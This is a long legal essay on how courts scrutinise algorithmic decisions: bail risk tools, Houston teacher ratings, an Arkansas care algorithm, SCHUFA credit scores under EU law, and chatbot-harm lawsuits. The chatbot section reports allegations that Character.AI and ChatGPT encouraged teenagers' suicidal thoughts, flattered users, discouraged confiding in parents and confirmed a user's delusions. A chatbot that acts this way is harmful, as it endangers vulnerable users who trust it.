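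Nobody can observe which type a defendant is, so the researchers compared people with similar files whom judges had treated differently, using both the text of the police statements and the recorded data. This assumes the files contain everything that influenced the judge, which is more believable in Utah than in a courtroom. Whether they rated decisions with the PSA as better depended on how much harm they assigned to each result. The more harmful one considers cash bail, the better the PSA looks, because judges who saw it imposed less. They present this as a demonstration of their method, and it does not provide a single verdict on the Utah judges.

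### Scoring the overrides of 62 judges

The strongest evidence against judges' overrides comes from an unnamed large mid-Atlantic city. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied 37,855 cases that 62 bail judges decided there between October 2016 and March 2020 (*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, 2023; final journal version 2025). Instead of the PSA, the city used its own risk tool, which it had tested on local defendants and updated several times. The tool recommended detention for about 16% of people.

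Judges overrode the tool in 18% of cases. They detained 12% of the people it recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining. They usually decided before the hearing, from a written report that also described the charges, the defendant's housing and any concerns the pretrial services officer had. Judges were legally required to consider only the risk that the defendant would miss court or be arrested again, so the researchers can evaluate these decisions more fairly than sentencing decisions, in which judges may pursue several aims.

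Judges may override a tool just because they prefer to release more or fewer people. To separate this preference from skill, the researchers compared each judge with the tool at that judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they asked what would have happened if the city had released the 80% with the lowest scores.

This requires an estimate for people whom the judge detained. Random assignment helps to provide it, since it gives judges of differing leniency much the same pool of defendants. Suppose that, among defendants at or below a certain score, judges who release 85% see 12% of those released get into trouble, and judges who release 95% see 13%. Extending this trend to a 100% release rate gives an estimated failure rate of 13.5% for a tool that releases everyone in this group and no one else. If a judge releases the same number of people and 16% get into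 trouble, the judge has chosen worse than the tool.

By this method, Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the tool and 10% did better. On average, overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points. They also estimate that 69% of judges did worse than they would have by choosing at random. Of the people whom judges released, 15.9% missed court or were arrested again, compared with an estimated 14.7% if everybody had been released. If that estimate is right, the people released were slightly riskier than the average defendant, even though the judges had detained about one defendant in six.

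These findings depend on extending a line to judges more lenient than some of those in the data. The researchers also tried a more cautious version that extended the line only as far as the most lenient actual judge and assumed a range of outcomes for anyone left over. At least 87% of judges still did worse than the tool. The results were similar when the researchers counted only new arrests or gave more weight to serious crimes. Luck is unlikely to explain the differences between judges, because those who did badly in the first half of their cases tended to do badly in the second half too.

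Some of the errors may come from the use of money bail rather than from poor prediction. The study counts defendants as released if they paid bail and went home, and as detained if they could not pay. When a judge sets bail at $5,000, the outcome depends partly on whether the defendant has the money. The judges who did worse used money bail more often, and they did especially badly among defendants who got out by paying it.

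### What set the better judges apart

The better judges overrode the tool at least as often as the others and were similar to them in years on the bench, race, gender and politics. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group, but with 62 judges and several characteristics tested, this could be chance.

The better and worse judges seem to differ mainly in how they used information that was not in the score. The worse judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicted little, and too little to warnings in the report, such as a threat to a victim. They also became more likely to detain low-risk people after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. In a survey, the worse judges said they gave more weight to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges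 said they gave more to mental health, drug use and what a defendant could afford. The better judges also tended to produce smaller racial disparities than the tool.

This part of the study is less certain than the overall figures because estimates for individual judges were too noisy to identify the best 10% by name. The researchers instead separated the judges who had very probably done worse than the tool from everyone else, so the "better" group includes some who may have done worse. Still, the findings suggest that training should teach judges which extra facts predict misconduct and which only seem to.

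Public pressure does not appear to improve overrides. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing a competitive election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. The judges returned to their usual behavior soon afterwards, and defendants' misconduct hardly changed. This fits Albright's argument that judges use recommendations partly as protection from blame. Judges can therefore start to follow a tool more closely for reasons unrelated to whether its advice is correct.

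### Squaring the city with Dane County

In the city, almost all judges did worse than the tool, but in Dane County the tool would probably have done worse than the judges. The studies made different comparisons, which partly reconciles these results. Angelova and colleagues adjusted the tool's cut-off to match each judge's release rate, so only the ranking of defendants mattered. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the recommendation as Dane County had written it, with a cut-off harsher than the judges'. A tool can rank people better than a judge does and still make more errors if its cut-off is too harsh or too lenient.

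The tools also differed in quality. The city's scores predicted misconduct nearly as well as a more sophisticated machine-learning model, whereas Dane County's scores for missing court hardly separated one group of defendants from another. The city's tool may have done better because it was tested and updated locally, though no one has tried both tools on the same defendants. The city's judges also had less chance to learn something useful that the tool didn't take into account, because they had usually made up their minds before hearing from anyone.

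An average result for a few judges in one county may not apply in another, because judges can decide similar cases very differently. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. In matched cases, the same magistrate reached the same decision 76% of the time, but two different magistrates agreed only about 55% of the time. Simple rules based on facts such as age and previous warrants could predict most of each magistrate's decisions, but the rules differed between magistrates. Two magistrates disagreed in 94% of cases involving people aged 24 or younger.

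### Reviews of the wider research

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from their review that risk tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. They cite an earlier analysis that combined 22 studies and found that the odds of incarceration were 37% lower where courts used a tool. If half of defendants would otherwise have gone to jail, that would reduce the share to about 39%, which is more than a modest effect. But more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, so the Dane County trial deserves more weight. Another review, of 21 articles, found little evidence that the tools widened racial disparities, but it also had few good studies to draw on.

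These effects are modest compared with those estimated in simulations. In a study of New York bail decisions that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that following a machine-learning model could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number in jail by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. Judges in that study released people with a 75% predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48% risk. The crime and jail estimates describe what might happen if a good model made the decisions, so a court can't use them to predict what will happen if a judge sees the model's advice and can ignore it.

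Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also find no sign of "automation bias", the tendency to rely on a computer's advice when other information should count. Judges often override the tools, and in Virginia the scores' influence faded over time. People in laboratory experiments also tend to stick with their own view. In one experiment, participants changed their prediction in only 7% of cases after receiving a computer's advice.

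This suggests that judges don't follow the tools blindly, but it does not mean that they rely on them the right amount. According to the review, judges in the Dane County trial followed the PSA 70% of the time. But the trial's tables give 70% as the rate at which judges agreed with the PSA without seeing it, so agreement alone cannot measure reliance. A judge can also override a tool often and still follow it when it is wrong. To detect that, researchers would need to know which advice was wrong and whether judges rejected it more often than the rest. Angelova and colleagues' results suggest that most judges in the city would not have done well on such a test.

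### A public formula is an easier test

Even the judges who did better than the city's tool were checking an open output. The city had trained them on its scoring system, and each report listed the facts the tool had used. The PSA is similarly open. In Utah, the judge's copy of the report gave the nine inputs and the past events behind them. If someone had entered another man's missed court date, a careful judge could have noticed the error, corrected it and worked out the new score.

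The judge could not have taken that last step with a secret formula like the one in Loomis's case. None of these studies tested whether judges would notice deliberately faulty scores. The judges were mostly disagreeing with the tool about a defendant, which they could do without knowing whether the software worked. Their frequent overrides therefore show that judges are willing to reject a score, but not that they can recognise a faulty one.

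## Teacher ratings in Houston and credit scores in Europe: the right to an explanation

In the bail studies, judges had to decide whether a score was right about the defendant. A court can instead ask whether the person scored has a fair chance to show that the score is wrong. A federal judge in Houston did this with teacher ratings in 2017, and European Union law does something similar with credit scores. With this approach, the judge does not have to understand the software, but someone still has to be able to find a mistake in the score.

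### How Houston rated its teachers

From 2011 to 2015 the Houston school district rated teachers partly with EVAAS, a program owned by the software company SAS. EVAAS is a "value-added" model, which is meant to estimate from standardised test results how much a teacher has contributed to students' progress. According to the court's opinion in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), SAS compared the average growth in a class's test scores with the statewide average for that grade or course. It then divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of how uncertain the estimate is. A result of 2 or more earned the top rating, one from -1 up to 1 meant "no detectable difference", and one under -2 earned the bottom rating, "well below".

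Suppose two teachers' classes are both estimated to fall 3 points short of average growth. The rating depends on that shortfall divided by its standard error. If the standard error is 1.6 for the first teacher, her result is about -1.9, which is rated "below". If it is 1.4 for the second, perhaps because she taught more students, her result is about -2.1, which is rated "well below". Only the second teacher is in the group the district wanted to remove. In 2012 the district made low value-added results a reason for not renewing a contract, and set a goal of keeping no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

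SAS kept its code and methods secret even from the district, which did not audit the scores. A teacher received general descriptions of the method and a list of the students linked to her. The teachers' expert had far more access to the code than any teacher would, but still could not reproduce the scores.

Scores were also difficult to correct. The district told teachers that changing one person's data would mean paying to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which could change everyone else's results. Judge Stephen Smith concluded that a teacher could not verify her own score without the data behind every teacher's score.

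### The due process ruling

The Fourteenth Amendment forbids states from taking someone's property without due process, and most of the teachers had a property interest in keeping their jobs. Under earlier rulings, a teacher facing dismissal must be told the reasons in enough detail to be able to show any error in them.

Smith relied on a 1982 case, *Banks v. Federal Aviation Administration*, about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs after urine tests showed traces of cocaine. The samples no longer existed, so the controllers could not have them retested. They had been able to question the laboratory's director, but the appeals court held that this was no substitute for a test of their own. Smith thought that teachers likewise needed a way to test their scores.

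The district replied that the score was only one factor, which a hearing officer could ignore. The Wisconsin court had accepted a similar argument in Loomis. Smith wrote that it "beggars belief" that an officer would freely disregard the number the district used to define an ineffective teacher. Smith's reasoning is more convincing than relying on a judge's own account of what influenced him, because the district had put its policy in writing.

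Smith did not order SAS to disclose anything. He wrote that the right remedy was "to overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact". In Pickett, the DNA case, New Jersey judges gave a defence expert access to the code. Under Smith's approach, the employer can either find a system that teachers can check or stop dismissing people on the basis of secret scores.

The teachers lost their other claims, including one that the scores had no rational connection to good teaching. One of their own experts had agreed that the scores correlated with teachers' effect on test results, and Smith held that the Constitution allows governments to use "blunt tools". His due process ruling therefore covered only whether SAS had correctly applied its own method to the right data, so a teacher who could recompute her score would still have no legal grounds to challenge a poor method.

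The ruling was not final, because Smith had only refused to decide the due process claim in the district's favour before trial. *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores* (Loewus, 2017) reported that the two sides settled that October. According to *Federal Suit Settlement*, a press release from the American Federation of Teachers, the district agreed not to use value-added scores to dismiss a teacher who cannot independently test or challenge them. It also paid $237,000 in legal costs. The local union's president said this ended the practice, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard. Nobody established whether any teacher's score had been wrong.

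### Arkansas: recalculating one person's hours

In Arkansas, litigation did expose errors. The state pays for carers who help disabled people at home with tasks such as washing and dressing. Until 2016, nurses had wide discretion over how many hours each person received. The state then introduced an algorithm that used about 60 items from an assessment to sort people into categories, each with a set number of hours. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and uses a wheelchair, had her care cut from 56 hours a week to 32, although her condition had not improved. Plaintiffs in a later case said the change had cut their hours by an average of 43%, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017).

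Legal Aid of Arkansas sued in federal court in 2016. Its lawyer, Kevin De Liban, asked Brant Fries, the University of Michigan professor who had developed the algorithm, to work out which category one plaintiff, Ethel Jacobs, belonged in. Fries went through her numbers, and after a break the state's lawyer admitted that the software had used the wrong calculation and said the state would restore her hours.

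The software supplier had installed a version that did not account for diabetes problems. Fries later reported that this had disadvantaged about 19% of the people in the programme, though he considered the choice of version a marginal call and not an error. The supplier had also coded cerebral palsy incorrectly, which gave hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, mostly too few. The supplier's president accepted that the coding error was the company's mistake.

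The algorithm fits on about 20 printed pages, so length was not the main obstacle. The state's appeals process had not found the errors either. At one point 196 people had appealed their hours and only nine had won, mostly Legal Aid clients who relied on procedural arguments. The error in Jacobs's case was discovered when someone who understood the rules applied them to her answers, much as a California criminalist found faults in STRmix by redoing its calculations in Excel.

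### When a credit score is a decision

European Union law gives people a right to an explanation, including from private companies. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. If a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still ask for a human to intervene, give their side and contest the decision. Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

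SCHUFA, Germany's dominant credit agency, sells lenders a score that estimates how likely someone is to repay. After a lender refused her a loan, a woman known as OQ asked SCHUFA how it had scored her. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) saw that this could leave OQ unable to get an explanation from anyone, because SCHUFA would not have to explain a decision it had not made and the lender generally would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. A commentary in Verfassungsblog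 (2023) points out that the ruling depends on this finding, so lower courts still have to work out how much a score counted in each new case.

### What the explanation must contain

The CJEU considered what an explanation must contain in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor credit risk. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet said it had given certain data about her "equal weighting" and sent her information suggesting that her credit was very good. The Austrian court noticed that this information was inconsistent with the refusal.

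The CJEU held that a company must explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied", clearly enough for the person to understand which of their data it used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough, because most people could not follow either. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell someone how far a change in their data would have changed the result. It also said that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain any difference between the result it gave CK and the one it gave the phone company.

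Austrian law had generally let companies refuse access if granting it would reveal a trade secret. The CJEU rejected this blanket rule. A company that claims secrecy must give the material to the regulator or court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. A judge can therefore examine the secret without making it public, but may need an expert to understand it.

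### What German courts did next

OQ's case returned to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which ruled in November 2025, more than seven years after the lender had refused the loan. PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* reports that she had scored 85.96%, which the lender treated as a "significantly increased to high risk", although SCHUFA had no record of her missing a payment. The court held that SCHUFA had to:

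- identify the data it had used and rank the factors by their influence on her score
- explain how changes in the data would have altered the score
- say whether information about her neighbourhood had played a part.

SCHUFA could keep its formula and its statistical comparison groups secret.

Other German courts disagreed about how far the right went. In April 2025, LG Bayreuth (2025), a regional court, held that SCHUFA had to disclose how much weight each input carried and could not refuse on grounds of trade secrecy. The same month, LG München II (2025) dismissed a similar claim because it found no automated decision. It also accepted the trade secrecy argument.

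In October 2026 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, overturned four decisions from Dresden and sent the cases back for a new hearing, ntv reported in *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026). According to Hubrig's *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (2026), a person can now demand the fuller explanation only if the score has really affected a contract. But the court also made that effect easier to prove. If SCHUFA sends a score and a refusal follows soon after, courts will presume that the score caused it. This presumption, which Hubrig calls the "lightning and thunder" rule, helps customers because they cannot see how a bank reached its decision.

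Hubrig's main objection is that people must wait until a score has hurt them before they can examine it. That is a real drawback, since someone about to look for a flat would rather find an error before being turned down because of it. Smith had been more generous to the Houston teachers, who could sue over a realistic threat to their jobs. But the teachers wanted to stop a policy, while the German claimants wanted information, so the courts were deciding slightly different questions.

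### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains a separate right to an explanation. Article 86 covers significant decisions that an organisation bases on the output of most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act, including systems for hiring, credit and public benefits. A person who believes such a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the organisation to explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 also covers decisions that are not fully automated, so a bank could not avoid it by having an employee approve each refusal. But Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right, which leaves the GDPR as the main route for people in OQ's position.

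Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment that took effect in July postponed the duties for the listed high-risk systems to December 2027. Those duties are in a different chapter of the Act, so the amendment does not appear to change Article 86's date. But it may delay the right in practice, because the rules that classify systems as high-risk also seem to be postponed, and a company could argue that Article 86 covers no systems until those rules apply. The amendment also postponed suppliers' duty to tell their customers how a system works, so a bank could owe someone an explanation without having the information to write one.

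### True but unhelpful, or plausible but false

An explanation is more useful for finding mistakes in a person's own data than for finding faults in the system. OQ, for example, would recognise someone else's unpaid debt on her record more easily than any expert could.

Even a true explanation can omit what matters. Suppose a lender requires 50 points for a loan. An applicant gets 45 for her payment history, 5 for the time she has lived at her address and 5 for her number of credit cards, then loses 15 because of her neighbourhood, which leaves 40. The lender tells her that ten more points for staying longer at her address would have got her the loan. This is true but omits that she would also have got the loan without the neighbourhood penalty, which she might have challenged as unfair. The Wiesbaden court's list would reveal the penalty.

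After losing in federal court, Arkansas began to send people lists of the answers that had changed since their last assessment. It then cut Dobbs's hours again. According to De Liban, officials restored them at about the time they discovered the cerebral palsy error. Even a completely accurate list of changed answers might have given her no hint that the software was mishandling her diagnosis.

A false explanation is harder to detect. CK had reason to doubt hers only because it contradicted the refusal. If Dun & Bradstreet had invented a plausible reason for a low score, she would probably have had no way to tell. A company that uses machine learning may itself be mistaken about the reason, because a common way to explain a complex model is to build a simpler one that approximates it and explain that one. The simpler model can match the original for most customers but be wrong about the customer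 who complains.

An expert appointed by the Austrian court had proposed that Dun & Bradstreet give CK the formula, her value for each factor and other people's scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether the same rule produced them all. The CJEU did not require companies to give customers all this, but a court that receives the protected material could have an expert make the comparison. The ruling requires judges to weigh the interests in disclosure, but it does not require them to test whether the explanation is true. To do that, a court would again need the access and expertise that a right to an explanation seemed to make unnecessary.

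### What replaces the system

Another objection is that stopping a flawed system may leave people worse off. In May 2018 an Arkansas judge, Wendell Griffen, barred the state from using the care algorithm. He did so because the state had not given adequate public notice of the rules, not because of the algorithm's errors, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018). The state held hearings, adopted a new rule and got the ban lifted in October. By then almost 2,400 applications were waiting and more than 2,800 people were overdue for annual assessments, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette later reported. The state switched to a different method the following January, and Legal Aid soon heard from about 30 people who had lost their place in the programme. In 2023 the state agreed to pay $460,000 to settle another lawsuit over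 cuts to care, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case over in-home care* (2023).

Human decisions can also be arbitrary. Arkansas officials said the nurses' discretion had invited favouritism, though people in the programme replied that the state had no evidence of it. Most bail judges in the large mid-Atlantic city did worse than the tool they overrode. People can question a human decision-maker, and Texas law lets a teacher facing dismissal cross-examine the witnesses against her, but a head teacher's stated reasons may be no more faithful to the real ones than a company's. Nobody in Houston or Arkansas compared the errors of the old and new methods, so we can't tell from either case which was better.

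A stronger reply is that a court does not have to choose between a secret system and no system. Houston's settlement would allow value-added scores again if teachers could test them. In April 2025, SCHUFA announced that it would replace its old score, which could draw on more than 250 factors. The new score uses twelve published criteria and lets customers add up their own points. SCHUFA began introducing it in spring 2026. Hubrig doubts that the new score is as transparent as SCHUFA claims, but customers who can recalculate their scores can at least catch the kind of mistake that Fries found in court.

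## Lawsuits over chatbot harm: what courts obtain from AI companies

Nobody can work out a chatbot's reply the way SCHUFA's customers can now add up their own scores. ChatGPT and similar products run on large language models, which learn from data to produce text and are opaque even to their engineers. People who sue over a chatbot mostly avoid this problem by arguing that a company sold an unsafe product. Courts have long judged products by how the maker designed and tested them and what it told customers. No jury appears to have reached a verdict in such a case by early December 2026, so the record is mostly rulings on whether cases can go ahead and what companies must hand over.

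### Judging a product without reading the model

An American claim for defective design often depends mainly on whether the maker could have used a safer design at reasonable cost. A claim for failure to warn depends on whether the maker warned users of a danger it knew or should have known about. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a legal guide, describes courts shifting from asking whether software in general is a product to asking whether a particular feature works like the warnings, default settings and safeguards that the law already covers.

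A judge or jury can answer these questions from ordinary evidence. Conversation logs record what the user wrote and what the chatbot replied. Internal emails, test results and risk assessments help establish what the company knew, and its advertising and warnings show what it told customers. Some design choices are visible from outside, such as whether an app checks a user's age. Evidence of a safer design often comes from the company's own use of a safeguard elsewhere.

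An expert can also try to recreate the conversation by running the chatbot, but the company may have replaced the version that the injured person used. Replies also vary, as the New York court in *Weber* found with Copilot. A log of the original conversation is therefore much better evidence.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app that lets users chat with invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google that October. She alleged that the characters posed as real people and licensed therapists, and that the app lacked basic protections for children.

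The companies asked the court to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge assumes the alleged facts are true and decides only whether they would support a legal claim. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. According to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, she treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". The lack of an age check could therefore count as a defect, unlike a character's opinions.

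The law professor Eric Goldman criticises this distinction in his blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*. He argues that nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what it expresses, and that designing an app is itself a form of expression. His objection is good when the alleged defect is flattery, which exists only in the chatbot's words. It is weaker for age checks, time limits and alerts to parents, which a court can assess without reading the replies. Goldman also argued that the First Amendment prevents the government from requiring age checks online, but a month later the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires them for pornography sites.

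Internal documents were important to the claims against Google, whose engineers had first built the underlying model. Garcia alleged that Google decided in 2021 not to release the model, and that employees had worried that users would read too much meaning into its text. Conway found it plausible that Google actually knew the product was defective. As Eric Goldman's blog points out, she could not yet consider whether anyone had fixed the problem after 2021. The full documents could have helped either side.

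The court never weighed them because the parties reported a settlement on 7 January 2026, which ended the case, according to a later order from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida (2026). Law360's *E.S. et al v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al* reports that Google and Character Technologies agreed to settle several suits at the same time, including one over another teenager's suicide. Nobody established whether the app was defective or caused Sewell's death.

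In *Testimony of Megan Garcia*, Garcia (2025) told a Senate subcommittee that her lawyers had read what her son wrote in the minutes before he died, but that she could not, because the company claimed the messages as trade secrets. A protective order makes sense for source code, which a competitor could copy, but it is hard to see what a competitor would gain from these messages.

### Raine v. OpenAI

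Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. Their claims include wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability, which does not require proof of carelessness. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged Adam's suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and discouraged him from confiding in his parents.

The Raines had Adam's conversations, so they could describe them before OpenAI had disclosed anything. According to their complaint, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, about six times as often as Adam did. They also say that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, but that nothing stopped the conversations. This makes the argument about design much easier to follow, because if the software detected the danger, the family only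 has to explain why the company did not make the product respond differently, not how the model works.

The family also has an example of a safer design. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports their claim that OpenAI blocks requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use the same technology for conversations about self-harm. OpenAI could reply that cutting off someone in distress may also do harm. To decide between these arguments, a court would need evidence about suicide prevention and the results of OpenAI's own tests, but neither side would need to interpret the model's weights.

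OpenAI drew on the same logs for its defence. AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* quotes the company's statement that ChatGPT repeatedly refused to answer Adam's questions about self-harm and directed him more than 100 times to crisis lines or people he trusted. Both sides' figures could be correct, because a reply that gives a suicide hotline's number also mentions suicide. The family's 1,275 mentions could therefore include some of the referrals that OpenAI counts in its favour. A jury would have to read the conversations to know which replies helped. OpenAI filed transcripts under seal, so the public cannot make that judgment.

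The case has moved slowly. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) grouped it with eleven other ChatGPT cases that February, which OpenAI supported and the Raines opposed. The order also paused disputes over disclosure and the legal validity of the claims until a coordinating judge took over. In August, a year after the Raines sued, Judge Ethan Schulman was still settling which lawyers would lead for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

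Grouping the cases should eventually help the families, much as the sub-postmasters' joint claim paid for the search through Horizon's error logs. The petition to the San Francisco Superior Court blames the same features of ChatGPT in each case: its memory of intimate details, human-like manner, tendency to agree with users, efforts to prolong conversations and constant availability. The lawyers expect to search terabytes of data and question many witnesses, which few families could afford alone.

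State governments have brought a different kind of claim. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes suits that eight state attorneys general filed on 14 October 2026, following one from Florida in June. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of telling parents and other customers that its products were safe when they were not, and rely partly on warnings from whistleblowers and incidents that OpenAI disclosed itself. A false advertising claim is easier to prove in one respect, because the state can compare what the company told the public with what it knew, and may not have to show that ChatGPT caused any particular death.

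### Causation, speech and misuse

To win damages for an injury, a plaintiff usually has to prove both that a product can cause this type of harm (general causation) and that it did so in this case (specific causation). Social media cases offer a preview of the argument over general causation in chatbot cases. In September 2025 a Los Angeles judge, Carolyn Kuhl, let 10 of the plaintiffs' 11 experts on general causation testify (Bronstad, 2025, *Judge Permits 10 Plaintiffs’ Experts to Testify in Social Media Addiction Cases*). She found their methods reliable. Experts on chatbots have had much less time to do research, and the products change faster.

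Logs are most useful for specific causation because they record the order of events, but they can be ambiguous. Shortly before his death, Sewell Setzer asked a character whether he could come home to her, and the reply urged him to. His mother considers this encouragement to die. The company could argue that the software was continuing a romantic story in which "home" had its literal meaning. A log also cannot show what would have happened without the chatbot, much as researchers cannot observe what detained defendants would have done if released. In *Raine*, OpenAI says that Adam had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT. That would be relevant but not decisive, because under California law a product can be a substantial factor in a death without being its only cause.

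The companies' broadest defence is that a chatbot's output is speech, which the First Amendment protects. Conway wrote in *Garcia* that she was "not prepared" to treat it as speech "at this stage". But she also let Character Technologies rely on its users' right to receive speech, according to the Free Speech Center. Goldman thinks strings of words are obviously speech and that the real dispute is over who is speaking. FIRE, a free-speech group, calls the judge's analysis cursory in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. The settlement came before any appeals court had decided whether chatbot output is speech. The answer may matter less than either side suggests, because calling the output speech would not automatically protect a company's decisions about age checks or its false statements to parents.

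OpenAI also blames misuse, arguing that Adam broke its terms of use, which required parental consent for users under 18 and banned getting around its safeguards. But makers are generally responsible for misuse they could have foreseen, and it is easy to foresee that a teenager will ignore terms of use. The defence is stronger when a user harms someone else. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that, in a suit over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, the company argues it could not have known what the gunman was planning and had no duty to warn anyone. The plaintiff, whose husband died in the attack, replies that the First Amendment does not protect the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. What OpenAI could have known depends largely on what the gunman typed and whether OpenAI's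 software flagged it.

Victims who were not users may have trouble getting those records. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself after ChatGPT allegedly confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. Her estate said in its complaint that OpenAI had refused to provide the full conversations. The estate relied on videos of them that Soelberg had posted online. His own estate's separate federal suit is continuing alongside the California cases, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

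### Twenty million conversations

Copyright cases have forced OpenAI to disclose far more than any publicly known order in a chatbot-harm case has. The New York Times, other publishers and a group of authors accuse OpenAI of training its models on their work without permission and of producing text that copies that work. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Can’t Nix Claims ChatGPT Outputs Infringe Copyrights* (2025) reports that in October 2025 Judge Sidney Stein, who is hearing the cases in New York, let the authors' claims about ChatGPT's outputs proceed based on two responses about George R.R. Martin's novels. Two examples can support a claim that copying happened, but they are too few to estimate how often it happens.

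The publishers needed logs for that, and OpenAI was routinely deleting some of them. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who handles disclosure in the case, ordered the company to keep output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had erased. OpenAI objected that this broke its promises to users, who expected deleted chats to disappear within 30 days. The duty to save new logs ended that September, but OpenAI had to keep those it had already saved under the order.

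The publishers had asked for 120 million conversations and accepted OpenAI's offer of a sample of 20 million. OpenAI then proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that appeared to involve the publishers' work, arguing that more than 99.99% of the logs were irrelevant. In November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to remove details that identified users and produce the whole sample. Stein upheld her decision in January 2026.

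OpenAI's percentage still leaves 2,000 conversations, which is 0.01% of 20 million. Measuring something rare also requires a large sample. If one conversation in 100,000 copied an article, a sample of 20 million would contain about 200 examples, while a sample of 20,000 would probably contain none. The conversations that copied nothing are also needed to calculate the rate, and Wang thought they could bear on OpenAI's defence that its use of the articles was fair.

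The privacy objection is serious because removing names and email addresses does not disguise someone who has described their job, town and illness to a chatbot. Stein relied on the combined protection of the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and a protective order. He also reasoned that users had voluntarily given their messages to OpenAI, unlike people whose calls the government secretly records. This is true, but few users can have expected a newspaper's lawyers to read their messages.

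Access to training data came with stricter terms. In a separate California case, a 2024 agreement let authors' representatives examine the data at OpenAI's office, on a secured computer without internet access. They had to sign a confidentiality agreement and could not bring recording devices. In the New York case, OpenAI provided virtual machines (computers simulated by software) for searching the data. The publishers' lawyers told the court that they and their experts had spent more than 150 hours searching when OpenAI's engineers erased the results on one machine. OpenAI recovered much of the material but not the original file names and folders. The lawyers did not think the deletion was deliberate, and OpenAI blamed a settings change that the lawyers had requested.

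These inspections suit a copyright case because a lawyer can search the training data for a particular article. The Raines could not learn from the training data why ChatGPT replied to their son Adam as it did. A sample of logs could be more useful to them, because it might show how often ChatGPT kept discussing suicide with people who appeared to be in danger, and so whether Adam's conversations were typical or a rare failure. A judge would have to weigh the value of that evidence against the privacy of people who had confided in a chatbot during a crisis.

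### The European Union's new liability rules

The new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, will soon give claimants in the European Union another way to deal with evidence that nobody can interpret. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software as a product and covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. Older rules govern products on sale before then, but a substantial update can count as a new product.

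The injured person normally has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. The directive makes this easier in two ways. First, if they present enough evidence to make the claim plausible, they can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets. Second, in certain situations the court presumes some of what the injured person would otherwise have to prove, though the company can always try to rebut the presumption.

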